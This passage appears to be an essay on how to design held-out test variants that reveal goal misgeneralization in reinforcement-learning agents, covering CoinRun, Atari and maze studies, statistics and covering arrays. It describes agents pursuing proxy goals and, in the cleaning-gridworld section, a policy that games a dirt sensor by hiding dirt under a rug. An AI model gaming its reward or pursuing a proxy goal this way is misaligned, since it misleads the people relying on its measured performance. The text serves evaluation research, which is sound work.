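| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

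In Pong, a new agent wins easily against the motionless opponent, and people do about as well as before, so the variant is not harder in itself. The original agent's drop in score from 16.0 to −12.6 must come from something it learned in training. In Boxing, people also do worse, so the variant tests adaptation to a handicap.

Kangaroo is a poor test for a different reason, which is that the agents failed to explore. People scored five times as much without the enemies, because they could walk safely to the joey that the mother kangaroo is meant to rescue. The transferred agent scored 0, but so did an agent trained on the variant. The original game also gives points for punching enemies, and Delfosse and colleagues explain that their agents had never reached the reward for finishing the level. The transferred agent had learned to earn points that the game does award, and without enemies it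 had no practised way to earn any. The designers see rescuing the joey as the real goal, but the reward function doesn't include that view.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the work to more than 224 variants of over 33 games. They tested agents from six pixel-based algorithms on 32 variants of 17 games. Most of these agents came from public collections, and all had trained only on the original games. In Pong, a DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15 and a PPO agent's from 18 to −15, while an IMPALA agent's fell only from 9 to 6, a change within the range of uncertainty. All these agents had trained against an opponent that followed the ball, so that fixed correlation did not determine what each agent learned. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA that may explain its better transfer,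 but they did not test them separately.

They also ran an online study in which about 130 people each played one game. Participants practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant for 15. Their scores rose on the variant in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and MsPacman. But the IMPALA agent lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse.

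Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variants partly because most agents had done badly on them, so the results don't measure how often agents fail on easier variants in general. People also always played the variant last, after about half an hour with the game, so some of their improvement may come from practice. Across all 32 variants, agents made some large gains. In StarGunner, a shooting game, the IMPALA agent's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

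### Lost skill on an easy level

Blüml and colleagues argue that easier variants can show that an agent learned the wrong behaviour, but harder variants cannot, because a drop in performance could come from poor adaptation. The claim about easier variants is too strong. A variant that people find easy can still be unfamiliar to an agent, and the agent can lose its skill on it without having learned the wrong goal.

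Colour changes show this most clearly. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. The PPO agent scored 391 on the original and 413 when all the blocks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and the ball were red, most likely because it could no longer find them. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw images. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the rules or the movement of objects still hurt their performance.

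One Freeway variant stops every car without changing any colours. Crossing the road is then trivial for a person, but the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8, and the score of an agent trained with C51, a relative of DQN, fell from 32 to 0. The goal was still to reach the top of the road. Perhaps these agents had learned to time their steps to moving traffic and had no cue for when to step once it stopped.

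The Pong result is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, arguing that the agent learned to stay level with the opponent. But an agent that was trying to return the ball, and estimated the ball's position from the opponent's height, would move its paddle in the same way and get the same score. That agent would have the right goal but wrong information about the ball. Under either interpretation, the variant shows that the agent depends on the opponent's paddle, which is the practical finding.

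### Comparing a goal-seeker with a fixed rule

Langosco and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a method that Laurent Orseau and two colleagues proposed in 2018, which calculates whether a goal-seeking agent or a fixed rule better explains a policy's path. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy's reward on the test levels is low and, on average, the goal-seeking explanation gives its paths a higher probability than the fixed-rule explanation does.

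In their grid, the calculation weights all accessible cells equally as possible targets, and weights all possible fixed rules equally. The table shows how well each explanation fits the scripted paths. Smaller numbers in the second and third columns mean a better fit.

| Scripted path | Goal-seeker, $-\log p$ | Fixed rule, $-\log p$ | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
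| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path in the capability failure consists of up to 50 random steps in four directions. A completely random path of 50 steps has $-\log p = 50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$, almost exactly the fixed rule's figure of 69. The fixed rule therefore explained the path no better than chance, and it fit better than the goal-seeker only because the goal-seeker did slightly worse than chance. The probability of 0.0674 means that the path showed no sign of a target, but it doesn't show that the policy was following a simple rule.

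The test can also miss the best-known kind of goal misgeneralization. In an open 20-by-20 grid, a policy might walk straight from the left wall to the right wall. A quarter of all fixed rules include the instruction "if the cell ahead is empty, go right", and each of them explains the walk as well as a goal-seeker with the correct target does. Only about one target in 400 is correct, so with Langosco and colleagues' weights, a fixed rule is roughly 100 times as likely as a goal-seeker, which has a probability of about 0.01. The test would therefore make a policy that had learned "go right" look like a capability failure, although it reaches the wall every time. The test works better in a maze, where a single rule about the next cell cannot produce all the turns that lead to a distant corner.

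Besides the amount of computation needed in large environments, Langosco and colleagues list other limits. It is generally hard to say in advance which goals an agent might have and how likely each one is, and multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the two categories. Harder levels add another problem, because an agent that falls into the first chasm leaves a path of only a few steps, which is too short to favour either explanation strongly. For games such as CoinRun, the practical test is to move the goal on levels that the agent can already finish.

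## Which parameter should be changed, and to what value?

The most useful parameter to change is one that training held fixed and that, when changed, would make an agent with the intended goal behave differently from an agent with a likely proxy goal. A tester can usually find it before running any agent by working out what an agent with each goal would do.

### From fixed features to predictions

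The first step is to list everything the generator keeps constant or ties together. Much of this is visible in the source code, but some regularities have no setting of their own, such as the wall beside the coin in every CoinRun training level. To find these, the tester can generate a few thousand levels, record as many features of each as possible, and look for features that never vary and pairs that always vary together. C-Procgen helps with part of this by reporting each level's settings, and Tan and colleagues found that calling this report takes about a fifth as long as one step of the original game.

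For each item on the list, the tester writes one or more possible proxy goals as rules that a program could follow. "Prefers the right-hand side" is too vague because it doesn't specify what the agent would do at a wall. "Move right at every step, and jump when something is in the way" is specific enough to predict a path on any level.

The list can get long, so it helps to start with the proxies an agent is most likely to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect these to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use features that are simpler or that the network tends to favour, or because they bring reward more often during an episode.

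The next step is to predict what an agent following each rule would do under each possible change. Here are the predictions for three rules in CoinRun.

| Change to the levels | Agent seeking the coin | Agent seeking the end wall | Agent that keeps moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh levels) | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| More obstacles | Gets the coin if skilled enough | Gets the coin if skilled enough | Gets the coin if skilled enough |
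| Coin in a random reachable place | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin in a random place, end wall permeable | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or turns back to it | Runs through the wall |

The tester keeps only the changes whose rows contain different entries, which rules out adding obstacles. Placing the coin randomly separates coin-seeking from the other two rules, and making the wall permeable separates all three. If two rules have the same entry for every change the generator can make, the tester cannot tell them apart with that generator and has to write new code or accept the ambiguity.

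### Which levels tell the goals apart

A change of parameter produces many levels, and some of them may still lead both goals to the same result. The definitions by Abdel Sadek and colleagues make it possible to sort them. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing with margin $C$ if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return. In symbols, the second condition is

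$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \left\{\pi : V^R(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C\right\}.$$

With $C = 0$, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger $C$, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy on them reduces the return, but by at most $C$.

Their full term is "possibly" distinguishing because an agent that pursues the proxy can still score well. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for eating the cheese, discounted by 0.999 per step, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner for the first time. The cheese is ten steps from the start, away from the route to the corner, so the best possible return is 0.99. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing. Another mouse goes to the corner just as quickly, then walks back and eats the cheese on step 50, for a return of 0.95. Both are optimal for the proxy, but only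 the first scores far below the best possible return. A tester who wants low scores from proxy-seekers should therefore end the episode when the agent reaches the proxy's target, or at least record where it went first.

A small maze shows how much the choice of levels matters. It has no loops and 13 cells: the start, 5 on the route from the start to the corner (including the corner), and 7 off that route. In training, the cheese was always in the corner. For the test, the generator puts it at random in one of the 12 cells other than the start. An agent that only seeks the corner walks through the same 5 cells every time and eats the cheese if it is in one of them, so it gets the cheese on 5 of 12 levels, or 42%, without looking for it.

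Now suppose that an agent leaves the route to get the cheese on a share $p$ of the levels where this is necessary, and always eats cheese that lies in its way. Its score with random placement is

$$s = \frac{5 + 7p}{12}.$$

A score of 71% corresponds to $p = 0.5$, an agent that goes for the cheese half the time when the cheese is off its route to the corner. The score therefore makes the agent seem to have learned the goal better than it has. Only the 7 off-route positions test the goal. If the tester uses just those, the score equals $p$ and the corner-seeker gets 0%.

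The formal definition would not have picked out these 7 positions, because it counts 11 of the 12 as distinguishing, all except the corner. In the maze game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, eating the cheese ends the episode. When the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, no mouse can reach the corner, so every policy earns zero on the proxy goal and counts as optimal for it, even standing still. A mouse that stands still misses the cheese, so the level is formally distinguishing. But an agent that learned to walk to the corner will eat the cheese on its way. Simulating the rule that the agent is likely to follow is safer than relying on the definition alone.

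### How one variant leads to the next

Moving the coin in CoinRun ruled out coin-seeking as the agent's main goal, but the agent could still have been moving right or heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell which. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back after overshooting. Their agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran through it every time.

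They also examined the critic during these episodes. If the whole network had learned to move right, the critic's value estimate should have stayed high beyond the wall. In a typical episode, it instead peaked around time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, and was lower once the character had passed through. The critic had learned to value the place next to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Their comparison of 950 images, with and without a coin, is consistent with this.

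To see which parts of the picture raised the critic's estimate, Langosco and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel influenced it. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too. The researchers caution that it is hard to tell from such maps whether an object raises or lowers the estimate, and that the coin may still matter somewhat to the critic.

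Because the actor and critic disagreed, a tester who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and would have been wrong in every episode. The critic's estimate is useful for forming hypotheses, but testing them requires observing what the agent does in a variant.

The "move right" explanation can be split further, because the agent might be moving right on the screen or moving away from its starting point, and these have been the same direction in every level so far. A variant that starts the character at the right-hand end and puts the coin at the left would separate them. An agent that moves right would push against the wall, while one that moves away from its starting point would run left. Langosco and colleagues did not test this, and did not need to for their purpose, since the agent ignores the coin under both explanations. It makes sense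 to stop adding variants when the remaining explanations predict the same behaviour on every level that the agent will meet in use.

### Ways a variant can go wrong

An agent can fail a variant for reasons unrelated to its goal, for example because the level cannot be solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate mazes by making each cell a wall with 25% probability, and they do not check whether a path to the cheese remains. Some levels have no path, so every policy earns zero on them, which lowers the average score of good and bad agents alike. The researchers therefore treat the score of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the highest that can be expected.

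A tester can also remove unsolvable levels directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already compute $d$, the length of the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese, for another purpose. The best possible return on a level is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When no path exists, $d$ is infinite and the best return is zero, so the tester can remove the level.

Whether a goal is reachable also depends on the rules for ending an episode. In a second maze game from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese is on a dish during training, but the cheese and dish are in different places in the test. Touching the dish ends the episode. If the dish blocks the only corridor to the cheese, the mouse cannot reach the cheese even though a path exists, so the researchers treat the dish as a wall in their calculation.

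A variant is also unfair if the agent cannot see what it is supposed to pursue. The CoinRun view scrolls with the character, and a network without memory cannot act on a coin that is off the screen. Shrinking the visible area, which C-Procgen allows, puts the coin off the screen more often. An object can also be on the screen but undetectable at the resolution the network receives, a problem that affected the line and gem images in the colour-and-shape maze test. Training a new agent on the variant, as Farebrother and colleagues did with Atari games, would reveal such a problem.

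How easy each object is to see can also determine which goal the agent learns during training. In the dish game, the mouse receives a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones so that agents would pursue the dish and show a clear case of goal misgeneralization. This is legitimate for studying a remedy, but their results do not show how often an agent would choose the dish if both objects were equally easy to see.

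Changing one feature can accidentally change another. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio of keys to chests, the agent could for the first time hold keys it had no way to use. These keys stayed in the inventory display, which the agent sometimes chased, so changing how scarce keys were also changed what the screen looked like.

The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues keeps more things fixed while changing the ratio of keys to chests. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Both have 13 objects, and the agent can open at most 3 chests in either, so the clutter of the maze and the maximum number of rewards stay the same. Some test levels still don't separate the goals, because an agent that hoards keys loses no reward if all the keys lie on the shortest path through the chests.

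Finally, a change can alter what the right behaviour is. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark is sound only if a single policy is optimal on all its training and test tasks. Changing the textures in CoinRun meets this condition, because the best action is the same whatever the background looks like.

If a change to the physics is hidden from the agent, it may be unable to tell which action is best. In many common simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects how the velocity changes, so a single observation does not reveal how strong gravity is. A network without memory must respond to that observation in the same way under weak and strong gravity, although the best actions differ. Irpan and Song conclude that the agent should receive whatever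 information it needs to work out the best action. The designer can add the value of gravity to the observation, or give the agent several past observations from which to infer it.

The same applies to several C-Procgen settings. One limits how well the character can steer in mid-air, which the single-frame agents of Langosco and colleagues could not detect until they missed a jump. Others change the rewards. A CoinRun variant in which the coin subtracts points would look identical to the original but call for the opposite behaviour, and an agent that ran to the coin would be doing what it learned in training.

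Moving the coin passes this check because "take the quickest safe route to the coin" is optimal before and after the change. Irpan and Song add that, even when the principle holds, a policy can be optimal on the training tasks without being optimal on all of them. The CoinRun agent learned such a policy. If one policy is optimal on both the training and test levels, but training did not force the agent to learn it, a failure on the test levels is evidence of what the agent learned.

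### Trying hand-written policies first

A tester can find most of these faults with little effort by running simple hand-written policies on the variant before testing a trained agent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains four cells of dirt and a bin, and it can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The training reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The true objective counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

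Before training anything, Osei wrote an exploiting policy, which covers any dirt it stands on, and an honest one, which always takes the dirt to the bin. She ran both for 40 steps on 20 random layouts.

| Hand-written policy | Sensor score (maximum 24) | Dirt delivered (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | 24.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 ± 0.4 | 3.6 ± 0.5 |

The sensor score does not distinguish the two policies, but the number of deliveries does on every layout. The honest policy averaged 3.6 deliveries because, even with the right goal, it did not finish within 40 steps on some layouts. A trained agent that delivers three or four pieces of dirt is therefore doing about as well as this policy.

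The setting differs from CoinRun in one respect. CoinRun rewards getting the coin, which is what the designer wants, whereas Osei's sensor rewards hidden dirt, so the training reward encourages covering it. The check works the same way in both. However, Osei did not test trained agents on the 20 layouts. She trained and evaluated them on a single fixed layout and does not claim that the results transfer to others.

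For a held-out variant, the tester needs one policy for the intended goal and one for each proxy goal. A policy with no goal is also worth adding, as the 13-cell maze shows. The table gives the share of levels on which each policy gets the cheese.

| Hand-written policy | Cheese in the corner, as in training | Cheese in any of 12 cells | Cheese in the 7 off-route cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 100% | 100% | 100% |
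| Takes the shortest path to the corner and stops | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Keeps one hand on the wall | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The wall-follower gets a perfect score on the variant without knowing where the cheese is. In a maze without loops, following the wall takes the mouse down each of the 12 passages once in each direction and back to the start after 24 moves, so it passes through every cell. With a limit of, say, 50 steps, the score would not distinguish this policy from cheese-seeking. Comparing the number of steps with the length of the shortest path would solve this, as would a time limit too short for a full tour.

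The same rules are useful after the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned each proxy goal into a reward function, which they used to score trained agents on the distinguishing levels but never for training. Where agents did badly on the intended goal, they did well on the proxy goal, and they still did well on ordinary levels. This points to goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure. For the keys-and-chests game, where a proxy reward is hard to define, they recorded the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory. A mouse that carries more than three keys in a level with three chests has collected more than it can use.

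### Small changes and large ones

A small change in value requires little extra skill from the agent but leaves the two goals close together. If the CoinRun coin moves only a few steps to the left, an agent running for the wall will usually pick it up. A large change separates the goals clearly but may require longer journeys and jumps that the agent has seldom practised.

The size of the change can determine which goal the agent appears to have. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze agent that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese at random positions in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes that contain what they call a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent cannot get the cheese in these mazes just by heading for the corner, so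 they correspond to the 7 off-route positions.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not simply ignore the cheese, as the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner appeared to. Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

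Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still helped to predict the choice when they took the number of steps into account. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent go for it, even though a wall may make the walk long. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different areas.

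Researchers also changed individual numbers inside the network that track where the cheese is, to make the agent behave as if the cheese were somewhere else. This worked less well the farther the new location was from the path to the top right corner. A tester who placed the cheese near that path would therefore have concluded that the agent seeks cheese, while one who placed it far away would have concluded that it seeks the corner. The agent has both tendencies, and the average of 71.4% depends on how many near and far positions the test set contained.

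A tester can try every value instead of picking one. For one wall layout and one starting position, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was, and they coloured each cell of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there. The maps show how far from the corner the cheese can be before the agent stops succeeding. Agents from better training methods succeeded on more of the maze, but some still had "blind spots", positions where they failed, which an average over random positions would have hidden. Each map comes from one training run and one layout, so another agent may not fail at the same positions.

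If a full map is impractical, it is better to start with a value well outside the training range that the hand-written policies handle easily, then move back towards the training range until the agent's behaviour changes. The value where it changes is more informative than a score at either end.

Colours and shapes have no such range, so it is hard to call a change in them small or large. The choice of value still matters. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, training an agent on one feature sometimes raised or lowered how much it valued another, which the researchers call feature confusion. A tester who swaps a red goal for a blue one may therefore be introducing an object that training has already made more or less attractive. The researchers avoided depending on one hand-picked replacement by testing every pair from 24 objects,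 made of four colours and six shapes.

### One parameter or several

Changing one parameter at a time makes a failure easier to explain. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) changes two, the positions of the goal and a patch of lava in a grid world. Both are fixed during training, with the goal in the top right corner, and both move in the test levels. An agent that walks into the lava may have learned a fixed path to the corner, or it may be heading for the goal but not recognise lava in a new place. The study distinguishes these explanations by inspecting the agent's policy, which is a decision tree that a person can read. Most agents are neural networks, whose policies can't be read this way.

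With a neural network, four test sets can do the same job. Let $V_{00}$ be the agent's average score when nothing moves, $V_{10}$ when only the goal moves, $V_{01}$ when only the lava moves, and $V_{11}$ when both move. The differences $V_{00} - V_{10}$ and $V_{00} - V_{01}$ give the cost of each change on its own. The extra cost of making both changes together is

$$(V_{00} - V_{11}) - (V_{00} - V_{10}) - (V_{00} - V_{01}) = V_{10} + V_{01} - V_{00} - V_{11}.$$

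If the agent scores 95 with no change, 85 with either change alone and 35 with both, each change alone lowers the score by 10 points, and the two together lower it by 60, which is 40 more than their separate effects combined. A tester who tried only one change at a time would have called the agent fairly robust. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters, so testing combinations is practical only for the few parameters that the tester selects based on their predictions.

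Changing several things at once can also be the better design when the agent has several possible proxy goals. For example, a mouse may have always found its cheese on a dish in the top left corner during training. If the tester moves only the cheese, a mouse that goes to the old spot could be after the dish or the corner. If the tester moves the cheese and the dish together, a mouse that seeks the dish passes the test. But if the tester separates the cheese and the dish from each other and from the corner, with none of the three on the way to another, the first one the mouse reaches shows which it was heading for. One set of levels then replaces two, provided the tester records where the agent went and not only whether it got the reward.

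## How many variants, levels and training runs are needed?

A tester needs enough variants to tell apart the goals an agent might have, and enough levels in each variant to measure how often the agent pursues one goal rather than another. This is sufficient for conclusions about one trained agent. Conclusions about the training method also require several training runs, sometimes a great many, because two agents trained the same way can end up pursuing different goals.

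### Variants for a list of goals

Suppose the tester has listed $n$ candidate goals, and each variant has two possible outcomes, such as whether or not the agent goes to the coin. With $k$ variants there are at most $2^k$ patterns of outcomes. Each goal needs a pattern of its own, so

$$2^k \ge n, \quad \text{which means} \quad k \ge \log_2 n.$$

Eight goals therefore need at least three variants. Three are enough only if the first splits the goals four against four and each of the next two halves the goals that remain. If each variant can exclude just one goal, the tester may need $n-1$, or seven. The average is about 4.4 when all eight goals are equally likely and the tester stops as soon as the answer is clear. Recording more than two outcomes per variant reduces the minimum. A tester who notes whether a mouse first reaches the cheese, the dish or the corner gets up to nine patterns from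 two variants.

It's worth running more variants than the minimum. With eight goals and exactly three variants, every possible pattern matches a goal on the list, so an agent with an unlisted ninth goal will look like one of the eight. A fourth variant adds eight patterns that match no listed goal. If an agent produces one of them, the list is incomplete.

This arithmetic also assumes that each goal gives a definite outcome in each variant. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied went for the cheese on 71.4% of the levels that tested the choice. For an agent like that, the tester has to compare rates, so the number of levels matters.

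### Variants for a list of parameters

Sometimes the tester has no good list of goals and wants to cover the parameters that training held fixed. In CoinRun, four of these are the coin's position, the background, the number of sections and the end wall. If each has one alternative value, with 0 for the training value and 1 for the changed one, the training setting is 0000 and there are 15 others.

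Changing one parameter at a time takes four variants (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) and never tests two changes together. Changing all but one also takes four (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110), and together with 0000 these variants contain every pair of values for every pair of parameters.

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Each row is a test, each column is a parameter, and any two columns contain all four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 somewhere. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the smallest possible number of rows for $k$ on/off parameters as the least $n$ that satisfies

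$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2 \rceil} \ge k.$$

For four parameters this is five rows, so the design above is as small as possible. Six rows cover up to 10 parameters and seven cover up to 15. In the proof's construction, the first row is all zeros, and the columns below it are all the ways of placing $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ ones in the remaining $n-1$ rows. With $n=5$, each column has three ones and one zero below the first row, which gives the four all-but-one variants.

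The drawback appears when an agent fails. This table shows which variants would fail for different causes, if the agent's behaviour were perfectly consistent.

| Cause of the failure | 0111 | 1011 | 1101 | 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| New background together with more sections | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| New coin position, and separately new background | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
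| New coin position, and separately new end wall | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A tester can identify a single cause of failure from which of the four variants the agent fails on. Two separate causes make it fail on all four, so the results no longer show what the causes are.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual method for finding which combination of values makes software fail. The tester lists every combination of values in the failing tests and crosses out those that also occur in a passing test. The remaining combinations are the possible causes. The method assumes a deterministic system, in which the same input always gives the same output. An agent's result on a variant is a rate over many levels, so the tester first has to decide what rate counts as a failure.

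One change in a held-out variant can hide the effect of another. If the new background makes obstacles hard to see, the character dies early and the tester can't tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin. Three of the four all-but-one variants include the new background. A sensible order is to run the four single changes first, drop or soften any that destroy the agent's skill, and then run the four all-but-one variants. This takes eight variants instead of 15, tests each change alone, and includes every pair of changes together in at least one variant.

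Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs of parameter values in ordinary software may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. They report that in one NASA database application, a single parameter value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Across the systems they examined, no failure needed more than six. Covering all triples for 10 on/off inputs takes only 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

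I would not apply those percentages to trained agents. A programmer's mistake usually sits in a branch of the code that depends on one or two conditions, but a neural network mixes all its inputs at once. There is no comparable count of how many changes it takes to make a network fail.

### Levels in each variant

Levels are the cheapest thing to add, since the agent only has to play them. If it reaches the goal on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independently generated levels, a standard 95% interval for its true rate is

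$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

An agent that succeeds on half of 100 levels could have a true success rate from 40% to 60%. With 1,000 levels the range is 47% to 53%, and with 10,000 it is 49% to 51%. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many levels.

The number required depends on how far apart the two explanations are. Suppose a goal-blind baseline scores $p_1$ and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an agent that scores $p_2$, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. Each policy then needs roughly

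$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

levels. For a baseline of 55% and a coin-seeker that scores 90%, this gives about 22. For the 55.50% and 59.13% that Armstrong and colleagues measured in CoinRun, it gives about 2,900. A tester with 100 levels would probably have seen no difference there.

The interval formula breaks down when the agent never fails, because it then has a width of zero however few levels there were. The remedy is to ask which failure rate $p$ would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ levels:

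$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An agent with no failures in 100 test levels may still fail on about 3% of the levels the generator can produce, and one with no failures in 1,000 may fail on about 0.3%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining trial results, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Tests of agents need a similar check, since the 3% means little if the log counts accidental pickups as successes.

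*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex. If only 40 of 1,000 levels have the coin in the top left, an agent that passes all 40 could still have a failure rate as high as about 7% on such levels. Only levels that test the goal should count. About 58 of 100 random levels of the 13-cell maze do, so the limit is about 5% rather than 3%.

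All of this assumes that the generator drew the levels independently. Levels that share one wall layout, such as the 122 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped, count as one sample of layouts.

### Same training, different agents

Some of the clearest early evidence that retraining can change the result of a held-out test comes from language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of the final layer, which picks the answer.

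The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, for instance by swapping who visited whom. A model that assumes the second sentence follows from the first because they share words will get all of these pairs wrong. Scores on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

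By contrast, five of the six main categories in the same collection gave fairly consistent results across the 100 models. A tester therefore cannot measure how much the training run matters on one variant and assume the same holds for another.

The models may also fall into distinct groups instead of lying along a scale. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that models that did well on such pairs and models that did badly occupy separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

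In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so they can't determine $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The values $\beta = 0.3, D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7, D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak below 5%. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting values. CoinRun with a fixed coin is underspecified in the same way, because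 two different goals fit the training levels equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended behaviour. If the training data rewarded the wrong solution, every run should show the same defect. Underspecification shows up as differences between runs.

They found such disagreement in every application they examined. Among fifty image classifiers that differed only in the randomness of training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which classifiers would do best on pixelated ones. In a medical example that comes close to a held-out variant, they trained 10 models to detect eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Two of the models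 were almost identical in how well their confidence matched the true disease rate on the four familiar camera types, but they differed markedly on the fifth.

Some of the spread between runs is only noise from a limited test set. If agents have true rates that vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each plays $L$ levels, then the observed variance is about

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{L}.$$

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the spread between runs caused by the finite test set from the spread caused by unstable training, using 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error rates fell from 0.80 to 0.21 points after the researchers removed the effect of the finite test set. The larger model's fell only from 2.24 to 2.08 points. This correction is needed before attributing a spread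 between runs to unstable training.

### A thousand agents in a small maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek, is the most thorough study of this kind for goals in reinforcement learning. They trained more than 1,000 agents and ran them for over 10 million episodes. When they used Langosco and colleagues' original code, agents trained to reach a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line in several training runs.

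They also noticed that shrinking the images could hide objects from the agent. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64, so each cell in a 25 by 25 maze is two or three pixels wide and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about 20%. An agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it could not see the line. The two yellow objects were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

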